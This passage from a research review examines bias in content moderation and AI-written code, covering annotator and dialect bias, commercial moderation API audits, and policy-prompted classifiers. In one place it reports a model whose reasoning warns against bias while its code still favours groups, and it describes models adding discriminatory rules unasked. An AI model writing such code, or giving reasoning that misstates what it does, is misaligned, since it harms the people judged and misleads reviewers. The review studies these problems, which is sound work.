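Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers with low scores on an implicit association test about gender and careers did. This test measures how much faster people sort words when, for example, words about men and careers share a key than when words about women and careers do. Psychologists dispute how well such scores predict behavior, and the same person can score differently on another day. The result may mean that unconscious attitudes don't matter for this task, or that the test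 doesn't measure them well. Either way, it gives companies no reason to screen programmers with the test.

The engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men were more likely to make similar mistakes than a man and a woman were. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy because more of their errors cancelled out.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation. If two programmers' errors each have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

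σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Suppose two programmers' predictions are each typically off by 10 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their predictions will typically be off by about 9.5 points, and if the correlation is 0.4, by about 8.4. (These correlations are illustrative.) This experiment supports mixed teams because their members make different mistakes, even if no member is less biased than the others. The usual argument for mixed teams is that women and minorities will notice bias that white men overlook. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If biased data leads both programmers to underestimate women by five points, their average will also be five points too low.

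There are reasons to be careful in applying these results to moderation. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, around 20 people or five in each group, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in their code.

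The task, predicting test scores, also had an objective answer. Knowing how gay men use the word "queer" might help a programmer spot a mistake in a hate speech classifier, but little knowledge of that kind would help with predicting test scores. The researchers gave each engineer a dataset, whereas in a company somebody chooses it, so some of what they attributed to biased data would there be the result of a person's decision.

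### AI models as programmers

Programmers increasingly let AI models write code, and a model can add a discriminatory rule that nobody asked for. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules with a testing program called Solar and a set of 343 tasks called SocialBias-Bench.

Each task is an unfinished piece of Python code. It lists a person's attributes, some relevant to a decision and others that should have no effect on it, followed by an empty function with a neutral description. In one task, the function should determine whether someone is suitable to be a journalist. In the paper's example of biased code, the finished function accepts people who studied journalism unless they are transgender.

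Solar tests the finished code by swapping values for gender, race, age, religion, education, marital status and employment status, and checking whether the program's answer changes. A program counts as biased if even one answer changes. The score is the share of runnable programs that are biased.

The researchers tested four models with five programs per task. They then tried two extra instructions. One told the model to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", and the other added that the model was a fair and impartial developer.

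| Model | No extra instruction | Reason and ensure fairness | The same, as a fair developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 36.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| CodeLlama 70B (Meta) | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% |

These versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude date from January and March 2024, and much more capable models have replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about the code that current models write.

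The fairness instructions increased bias in most of the models. Rabbi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes. Another possible explanation is that a model told to be fair adds points for disadvantaged groups, which Solar also counts as bias. When race affected the decision, GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison white people and CodeLlama Asian people. Switching models could therefore change which group a company's software disadvantages, even if the instructions stay the same.

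The amount of bias also depended on the models' settings. When the researchers made the output less random, the share of biased programs rose from about 28% to 65% for CodeLlama but fell from 40% to 19% for codechat-bison, so test results at one setting may not hold at another.

More specific instructions worked much better in a study of newer models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions that judge people's credit risk, income or likelihood of reoffending. They applied each function to real datasets, changed one protected attribute at a time, and called the function biased if this altered the decision for more than 10% of people. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, 78% of its functions for predicting income were biased by sex. When the prompt explained what a protected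 attribute is and named the one in question, the figure fell to zero, as it did for every other protected attribute they tested.

The functions could still be unfair despite a score of zero, because the model tended to obey by leaving out the named attribute, and other attributes can reveal it. For example, the income dataset has a field for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A function that used this field instead of sex could treat men and women differently and still pass. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. When the researchers first asked the model which attributes it would need, the share of reoffending functions that were biased by race rose from 7% to 80%.

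AI models can write less biased code if they reason first, even if the prompt doesn't mention fairness. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on code for hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. On average, reasoning lowered the share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, but rose from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

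Some of this improvement may not be real. The three models whose bias fell the most also had the largest drops in code quality, as scored by an automatic checker. For CodeLlama-7B, the share of biased programs fell from 78% to 21%, but its quality score dropped from 0.47 to 0.14 out of 1. The researchers measured bias by searching the code for rules that score groups differently, without running it, so a broken program could count as unbiased.

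A model's written reasoning also does not reliably match its code. In one case, a model's reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, but the rule it then wrote gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority. Sun and colleagues built a tool that detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model writes any code. The tool reduced the share of biased programs from 56% to 9% on the kind of tasks it was designed for but, without retraining, only from 60% to 54% on 32 tasks from the Solar project.

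None of the studies tested content moderation. The programs in these studies make decisions from a list of a person's attributes, while a moderation classifier mostly processes text. The results are more relevant to the code around the classifier, such as a function that sets thresholds by country or selects accounts for extra scrutiny.

### Separate checks on the code

If general appeals to fairness don't work, a company can divide the programming work among several AI models. Rabbi and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 imitate a software firm by acting as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The team's programs were biased 24.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the developer working alone. Removing only the tester lowered the figure to 20.8%, but removing the requirements engineer as well raised it to 37.0%. This suggests that deciding which information is relevant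 before writing code helps reduce bias.

Telling every agent on the team to consider fairness raised the share of biased programs from 24.5% to 31.1%. The researchers suggest that responsibility became so diffuse that no agent acted on it. But they ran each task only once. Even if the instruction had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the two sets of programs as independent.

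Their most successful method divides the work among separate agents. One reads the task, lists the attributes that the decision requires, and forbids all others. After the developer writes the code, a reviewer checks it for forbidden attributes and a repairer rewrites the function. They repeat this up to three times. The share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9%, a 65.1% reduction, and the programs also made better use of the relevant attributes. The 48.4% already includes any benefit from the list, so the reduction measures only the effect of the reviews and repairs. This test also used only GPT-3.5, with one run per task.

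Nearly all the programs that were still biased at the end treated people differently by employment status. The reviewer tended to accept this as reasonable because employment and income are related, and the researchers think the developer used it for the same reason. The developer and reviewer were both copies of GPT-3.5, so they overlooked the same bias, much as two male engineers tended to make similar errors in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. A reviewer based on a different model might catch more of these cases, but the study didn't test one.

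## Bias from labels and training data

In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, most of the bias in the engineers' programs came from the training data. A moderation classifier's training data can be biased by who wrote the posts, how they were collected, which words happen to accompany abuse, and which people or models labeled the posts.

### Who wrote the examples

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released a set of 16,907 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither, and other researchers began training hate speech classifiers on it. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, checked who had written the tweets that were still online in May 2017. One user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets. Two others had written 2,284 of the 3,126 sexist ones, or 73%.

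A classifier can do well on this data by learning one person's habits. Most of the racist tweets attacked Islam, so a classifier could learn little from them about recognising racism against Black or Asian people. About 14% of the sexist tweets mentioned *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. Around 30% of all the hateful tweets were retweets, and annotators marked a quoted insult as hate speech even when the person quoting it was objecting to it. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to remove posts by people who complain about abuse.

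An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a random split puts the same author's tweets in both the training data and the test data. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes how researchers kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and put all of a user's tweets on the same side of the split. This makes the test more reliable, but the dataset still has too few racist authors. By 2020 only six of the racist tweets could still be found online, presumably because the main author's account was gone.

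### How researchers found them

Researchers rarely sample posts at random because most are harmless. Klubička and Fernández cite a count of Yahoo comments in which 3.4% of those on finance articles and 10.7% of those on news articles were abusive. To find enough abuse, researchers usually search for slurs and heated topics. For one popular dataset, Davidson and colleagues started with 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech. Annotators marked 83% of the resulting 24,783 tweets as offensive or hateful.

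Test scores on such a dataset can be misleading. If a classifier had false positive and false negative rates of 10%, its flags would be right 98% of the time on the Davidson data, but only 24% of the time on a site where 3.4% of posts are violations. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that classifiers' published scores on popular datasets fell sharply under more realistic conditions. They fell most on datasets that researchers had built by targeted searches and on those with more implicit abuse.

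Search terms used to collect tweets can also create false associations between ordinary words and labels. HateBase lists usually harmless words such as "bird", "charlie" and "yankees". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simple classifier trained on the Davidson tweets treated these words as evidence that a tweet was not hate speech. The search had probably pulled in many harmless tweets about birds and baseball.

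### Words that stand in for abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, studied a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. Annotators had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave the discussion.

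The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a held-out sample were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the approximate share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

Pr(toxic | "gay") = Pr("gay" | toxic) × Pr(toxic) ÷ Pr("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives 48% for "queer" and 6% for "heterosexual". The annotators may have labelled all of these comments correctly. But people on Wikipedia's discussion pages used "gay" mostly as an insult, and the training data contained too few other uses for the classifier to learn the difference.

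To reduce the bias, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples to the training data. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected identity words from Wikipedia articles, matching them to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short. The passages didn't need labeling, but the researchers checked 1,000 and found 99.5% harmless. For comparison, they also trained a classifier with 4,620 random passages.

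They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates. To measure bias, they added up the gaps between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The targeted passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. But someone must list the affected words beforehand, and the method works less well for words with many uses, such as "black" and "white".

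AUC, a common accuracy measure, can miss this kind of bias. It is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave higher scores to all comments about short people. Its AUC was 0.93 within each group, whether the comments were about short, average or tall people, because toxic comments still usually scored higher than harmless ones in the same group. When the researchers combined the groups, AUC fell to 0.79. A company that calculated AUC separately for each group would see no difference, even though a single threshold would remove many more harmless comments about short people than about the others.

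### Annotators and dialect

Classifiers can also treat a dialect as a sign of abuse. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues used software to estimate the probability that a tweet was in AAE, and compared these estimates with the labels in the Davidson dataset and a larger one by Founta and colleagues. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and calculated its false positive rates for tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English.

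| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (24,783 tweets) | Offensive | 0.42 | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta (99,996 tweets) | Abusive | 0.36 | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates leave out the harmless tweets that annotators had already mislabelled.

Overall accuracy on the Davidson tweets was higher for AAE, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. The classifier therefore got 5.7% of the AAE tweets wrong, and those errors include every tweet it wrongly called offensive. It made that mistake on 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, so such tweets were at most 12% of the AAE total. Annotators had therefore marked at least 88% of the AAE test tweets as offensive, and a classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would usually agree with them. The share may be this high partly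 because the HateBase search would have collected AAE tweets that contained slurs and missed ordinary ones.

The bias also appeared in tweets that had not been selected for containing slurs. Sap, Card and colleagues applied the Davidson classifier to tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. On average, it gave Black users' tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users' tweets. These tweets were not labelled for offensiveness, so the researchers had to assume that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

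In the Founta data, a reclaimed slur that is common in AAE explains some of the pattern. Two forms of it were the strongest predictors of the label "hateful", and removing the tweets that contained them lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, so deleting the slur from a list of banned words would not have solved the problem.

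To find out whether annotators would decide differently if they knew the dialect, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of 1,351 tweets got five sets of answers in each of three conditions, from 334 workers in all. About 350 of the tweets were in AAE, according to the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the last saw its author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

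| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The results are good evidence that annotators' answers depend on what a company shows them. They are weaker evidence that knowing the dialect caused the change, because the instructions for the last two groups also explained that certain words are harmless in AAE. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The drop in "offensive" labels also doesn't necessarily mean the labels became more accurate, since some of the tweets may have been abusive.

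### Annotators' beliefs

In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined which annotators are harsher. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English (AAE) as very slightly more racist (0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts.

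The AAE posts in that test contained no swearing, which may be why the effect was so small. In a second test, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar, and conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Still, the results suggest that annotators' prejudice contributes more to under-moderating racism than to over-moderating Black users.

White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts in the first test, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. This is a reason to doubt that a company can fix its labels just by recruiting annotators of a particular race. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that people who don't speak AAE are overrepresented among Mechanical Turk workers, and that experts are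 prone to biases similar to those of crowd workers.

### Language models as annotators

Companies and researchers can now have language models label posts, which is much cheaper than paying people. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for tweets in standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the models more likely to give AAE tweets labels such as "hate" or "abuse", whereas the same kind of information had made human annotators more lenient.

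Nobody has established why, but there are several possible reasons. The human annotators learned that particular words are harmless in AAE, and a prompt that only names the dialect doesn't include that information. The dialect's name could also have the same effect as "gay" in the Wikipedia data, if it often appears near discussions of slurs and offence in training text. A third possibility is that some people were trying not to look racist, which may not influence a model that labels tweets one at a time. An experiment could separate the first two explanations by giving a model the dialect's name alone, the list of harmless words alone, or both.

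The bias appears in many language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran a swap test on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 messages in both standard English and African American English (AAE), keeping the meaning the same. On average, the models were 9 percentage points more likely to call the AAE version toxic and 15 points more likely to call it angry. Eighteen of the 19 models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 called them angry more often. Because the models all judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement could partly reflect how he worded the messages.

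In a separate test, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography. The effects were much smaller. Black names made models 1.2 points more likely to call someone aggressive. For hiring, models rated people with Black names 3 points more hireable than people with white names, but rated AAE writers 31 points less hireable than writers of standard English. He suggests that developers have trained models to avoid bias over names, which auditors notice most easily. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain Okpala and Cheng's result, because naming the dialect should have made the risk of bias easier to notice.

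*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that traces of dialect in a text changed models' hate speech decisions more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did, although larger models were more robust. A company that tests its annotating model by swapping only names or identity words could therefore miss most of the bias.

Language models can also help repair labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, reports that Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets from a Black-associated dialect into a white-associated one, then used the translations to correct the labels. A classifier trained on the new labels had a lower false positive rate on Black-associated tweets. However, this method makes the white-associated dialect the standard for judging everyone, and a translation may lose the difference between a reclaimed slur and a hostile one.

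### When annotators disagree about the right answer

All these false positive rates assume that each post has a correct label. Critics object that whether a post is offensive depends on the reader, so it may have no correct label. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed 74% of the time about whether a tweet offended them personally, compared with about 63% expected by chance. They did better on whether it could offend anyone, agreeing 76% of the time compared with 54% by chance, but they still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

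The objection is strongest for questions about feelings. A platform can instead ask whether a post breaks a written rule, which leaves less room for disagreement. Some answers are also plainly wrong. An annotator who flags "I saw his ass yesterday" has misread it, because in AAE it just means "I saw him yesterday". But *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that annotators for both the Davidson and Founta datasets worked from detailed definitions, and the labels were still biased against AAE.

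One response is to keep annotators' disagreements in the data. Sap and colleagues argue in the follow-up that a majority vote discards too much information, and suggest training models to predict how labels vary between annotators. If three out of ten annotators consider a post abusive, the platform could send it to a human reviewer instead of treating it as certainly harmless, though someone must still decide what happens to the post.

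Keeping every annotator's label, instead of only the majority label, also doesn't help if no speaker of African American English (AAE) labeled the post. Suppose 15% of a company's annotators speak AAE and the company assigns five annotators to each post at random. AAE speakers will form a majority on fewer than 3% of posts, so other annotators will nearly always decide a majority vote. On 44% of posts, none of the five will speak AAE, so even the full set of labels won't include an AAE speaker's judgment.

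The other response is to choose annotators who know the language of the group concerned. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, did this when labeling emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only African American speakers of AAE decided the labels for tweets with many features of the dialect. Measured against these labels, the popular emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets with many AAE features, compared with 25% of the other non-angry tweets. Profanity influenced the classifiers and the annotators who didn't speak AAE more than it influenced the AAE speakers.

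Only three AAE speakers labeled tweets, and Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because so few people can't represent a whole community. A wider panel labeled the other tweets, so some of the gap could come from the change of annotators. Also, a tweet can be angry without breaking a platform's rules. Even so, asking speakers of a dialect what a phrase means seems better than taking a general majority vote, because they know things that other annotators don't. Their judgment is less decisive on what a platform should forbid, because Black users disagree with each other about that, and a post in AAE can insult someone else, whose view also counts.

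### From a biased label to a removed post

The error rates of 46% and 26% came from classifiers that Sap, Card and colleagues had trained themselves, although the Allen School's own news item attributed them to a tool used by Twitter. These experiments don't show how platforms' own tools perform, because platforms have their own training data, which outsiders seldom see and which may be better or worse than the public datasets.

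The labels also differ from platforms' moderation decisions. "Offensive" in the Davidson data means offensive but not hate speech, and a platform may allow such posts. None of the experiments measured how many real users lost posts or accounts.

The same bias can help or hurt the same people, depending on how a website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives scores that are too high to comments containing the word "gay". If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments about gay life will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

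## Tests of moderation systems from the outside

Many websites buy moderation from technology companies, which rarely share their code or training data. Outsiders can still test these products with black-box audits.

### How a black-box audit works

Companies usually sell moderation through an API, a connection that lets a website's software send in a text and get back scores. An auditor uses the same connection:

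1. Choose texts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, and note which group each one mentions.
2. Send every text to the service and store the scores.
3. Choose a threshold and count every text that scores above it as flagged.
4. Compare the flags with the labels, and calculate false positive and false negative rates for each group.
5. Run swap tests on some of the texts and see how far the scores move.

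Several of these steps require judgment. A service may return separate scores for hate, insults and threats, and the auditor has to decide which scores match the labels. The choice of threshold can also make a good service look bad, so auditors often report AUC too, which measures how well the scores separate hateful texts from harmless ones across all thresholds.

HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, was an early test suite for this purpose. It tests particular skills, such as understanding negation or recognising counter-speech, which challenges hate speech and often repeats its words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that HateCheck's developers tried it on Perspective API, a moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They found fewer faults than in the research models they tested, and no systematic bias against particular groups, but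 Perspective still handled negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs poorly. HateCheck didn't cover dialect.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues' own audit was much larger. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to Perspective API and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the first of three experiments, they compared the services' decisions with the labels in four English datasets:

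- Civil Comments: 50,000 fairly long comments, in which the abuse is mostly explicit.
- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts, again with mostly explicit abuse.
- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus: 33,000 posts, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it.
- ToxiGen: 7,800 statements, partly machine-written, that often insult a group without using a slur.

Each cell in this table gives the false positive rate, followed by the false negative rate.

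| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8%, 8% | 44%, 20% | 13%, 25% | 7%, 52% |
| Google | 58%, 2% | 77%, 4% | 50%, 22% | 39%, 36% |
| Microsoft | 20%, 28% | 61%, 10% | 32%, 42% | 16%, 64% |
| OpenAI | 17%, 26% | 41%, 9% | 9%, 53% | 6%, 33% |
| Perspective API | 3%, 21% | 42%, 21% | 22%, 55% | 1%, 75% |

OpenAI's false negative rate of 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the statements were hateful, so a false positive rate of 6% and a false negative rate of 33% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. That accuracy implies a false negative rate of about 54%. The other four services' error rates on ToxiGen are consistent with their reported accuracy.

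The services missed far more hatred when it was implied. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but 52% of those in ToxiGen. One ToxiGen statement ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is racist though it contains no slur and names no race.

Google's service had the opposite problem, wrongly flagging between 39% and 77% of harmless texts. A website might tolerate this if a moderator carefully checked every flag, but a site that automatically deleted flagged posts would remove a large share of its users' harmless posts.

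Perspective API's results on ToxiGen show why the threshold matters. It missed 75% of the hateful statements, yet its AUC was 0.83, so it usually gave hateful statements higher scores than harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more of them, but its false alarm rate would have risen above the 1% in the table. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the providers gave their customers little guidance on where to set the threshold.

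A buyer should also be wary of the seller's own test results. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for its Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other datasets.

The results for particular groups were sometimes much worse than the averages. ToxiGen had 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385, so its flags were almost useless for telling which of these statements were hateful. The services also often missed hatred of disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular missed hatred of Asian and Latino people.

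The group that fared worst varied by dataset. On HateXplain, Amazon's and OpenAI's services were best at separating hateful from harmless posts when the posts were about LGBTQIA+ people, but on Civil Comments they were worst for that group. A company that tests on a single dataset could therefore focus on the wrong group.

### Which words move the score

These comparisons all depend on the labels, which may be biased. The second experiment, a swap test, largely avoids this problem. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with a word for a marginalised group and one for the corresponding dominant group. They swapped these terms to make 25,738 sentence pairs from the artificial templates of Dixon and colleagues, and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

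Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. An increase of 0.24 would take a post from 0.30 to 0.54, so a service with a threshold of 0.50 would remove it. Amazon's service was the most biased overall, against Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI's was the least. Words for Latino people often lowered the score compared with words for white people, which may help explain why the services missed hatred of them.

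Google's service had done very badly on texts about Muslims in the first experiment, but swapping in the word "Muslim" had little effect on its scores. The reason is unknown, though Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service was reacting to related words, such as "Islam". A swap test can only detect bias linked to the words that the tester swaps.

Equal scores also don't prove that a system works well. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a swap test to measure a method for making language models' toxicity scores fairer. They prompted the model to give nearly equal scores to sentences that differ only in the group they name. In one test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the typical spread between groups fell from about 0.34 to 0.01. But the researchers didn't measure accuracy, and a program that scored every sentence 0.50 would have no spread.

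For the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method hides different combinations of words and averages the change in score when a given word returns. Suppose a service gives these scores to a two-word post:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "proud" | 0.05 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
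| "proud gay" | 0.40 |

Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if "proud" is hidden and by 0.35 if it is visible, so the Shapley value for "gay" is the average, 0.375. The value for "proud" is −0.075. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40. A 20-word post has more than a million possible combinations of hidden and visible words, so software tests only some of them. Even so, this experiment took over a million queries.

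Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed heavily to false alarms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hate speech that the services missed. The services appear to rely on individual words when they should judge the meaning of the whole sentence.

Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective API's. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's and none of Google's or Perspective API's. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service removes counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, which would require knowing how many such posts it correctly left alone.

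The two readers also disagreed with some of the labels. They thought 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false alarms were hateful, and 7% to 12% of its supposed misses were not hateful. They were unsure about many others. This makes the published error rates somewhat uncertain, but mislabelling on this scale could not explain a false positive rate of 77% or the effect of the word "gay" in the swap test.

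### Systems that apply a written policy

Websites that use Perspective API will need a replacement. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) describe it as deprecated and expect it to shut down. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users have included the *New York Times*.

Language models will probably replace fixed classifiers. To change a rule in a fixed classifier, a company usually has to collect new labels and retrain it. If a language model reads the policy in its prompt, the company can edit the policy instead. This makes it easy to add an exception for reclaimed slurs, but the model still has to recognise when a slur is reclaimed.

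Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way, and the researchers compared the majority's judgment with each system's decision. Four of the systems were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

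They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would match the community on 59% of them. But its chance agreement would also be 59%, so its kappa would be 0. A program that called 59% of the posts reclaimed would have a chance agreement of 0.59² + 0.41², or about 52%. It would need to match the community on about 66% of posts to reach a kappa of 0.30.

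The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and the moderation systems were no better as a class than the general models. Results were best for the b-word. They were worst for the n-word, which Black communities have reclaimed, and only Llama 3 had a kappa above zero for it, at 0.04.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it mainly to check people's requests to chatbots, so its failure here is a reason not to use it on social media posts, rather than evidence that it does its intended job badly. Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to excuse, because its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. That definition shouldn't cover friendly use within a group, but the model still flagged many reclaimed uses as hate.

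However, the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from this difference in instructions.

### A better score without better judgment

Chance and Chang then gave the general models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, and told them to assume that the author was a group member. This helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The models also began to repeat the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever answer they gave.

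ShieldGemma returns the probability that a post breaks the policy in its prompt. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision (the share of posts labelled reclaimed that were reclaimed) and recall (the share of reclaimed posts that the system found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

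Chance and Chang concluded that ShieldGemma had become more lenient overall but no better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. The amendment lowered the average probability of a violation for both kinds of post. More posts therefore fell below the threshold of 0.50 and counted as reclaimed, and because most posts in the dataset were reclaimed, many of these new decisions were right. A program that labeled every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

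Their conclusion may be slightly too harsh. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the amendment slightly widened the gap between the averages. Comparing AUC before and after the amendment would show whether ShieldGemma got better at telling the two apart. Either way, a platform that made this change would probably leave up more genuine abuse along with more reclaimed posts.

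With only 100 posts per slur, the margin of error for each kappa is roughly ±0.2, so the slightly negative values for the n-word are consistent with zero or weak agreement. Most of the models date from around 2024, and today's are far more capable. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models would do, though it gives companies good reason not to assume that a moderation product interprets reclaimed slurs correctly.

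### Learning exceptions from mistakes

*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) reports more success with newer models and more specific instructions. Its method, LEDGER, adds a short list of rules learned from the moderating model's mistakes, without changing the model or the official policy.

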